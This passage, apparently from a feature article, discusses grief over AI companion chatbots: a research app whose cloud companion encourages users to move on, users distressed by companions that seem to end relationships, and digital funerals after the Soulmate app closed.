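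The researchers designed an app around that idea. Its companion is a small cloud, so that users expect from the start that it won't last. When a user makes progress with other people, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider ending their relationship with the companion. It then shows them what they've learned and encourages them to use it with people they know. The researchers also want role-play to be clearly fictional and to serve as practice for real relationships.

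Nobody has yet tested whether these designs reduce grief, and one looks risky because the cloud itself proposes the ending. The researchers found that people coped better when they had decided to leave, while those whose companions seemed to break up with them were often distressed. A user who relies on a companion because other people have rejected him may take its proposal as another rejection rather than a sign of his progress.

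Ending a relationship with a chatbot can be hard even for people who choose to do it. Those who coped well may have left because they were ready to. One user left after a companion had helped them realize they were transgender and given them the confidence to start living openly. But a married man deleted an app because he was spending more and more time in a story about a prince and the female knight who protected him. Afterwards he felt "broken", even though he had a wife and children he loved.

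Users who grieve for a chatbot are often dismissed or mocked. Researchers call this disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that other people don't accept as legitimate. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, some of its users held digital funerals, which let them grieve together, much as temple services did for Aibo owners. Cheng Yu had told nobody about Ai Rui, and people in that position can't easily ask friends for that kind of support.

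The man who lost his knight wrote that his emotions had been real even though she was "just lines of code". People usually dismiss this grief because the companion was only a program, which he had already acknowledged.
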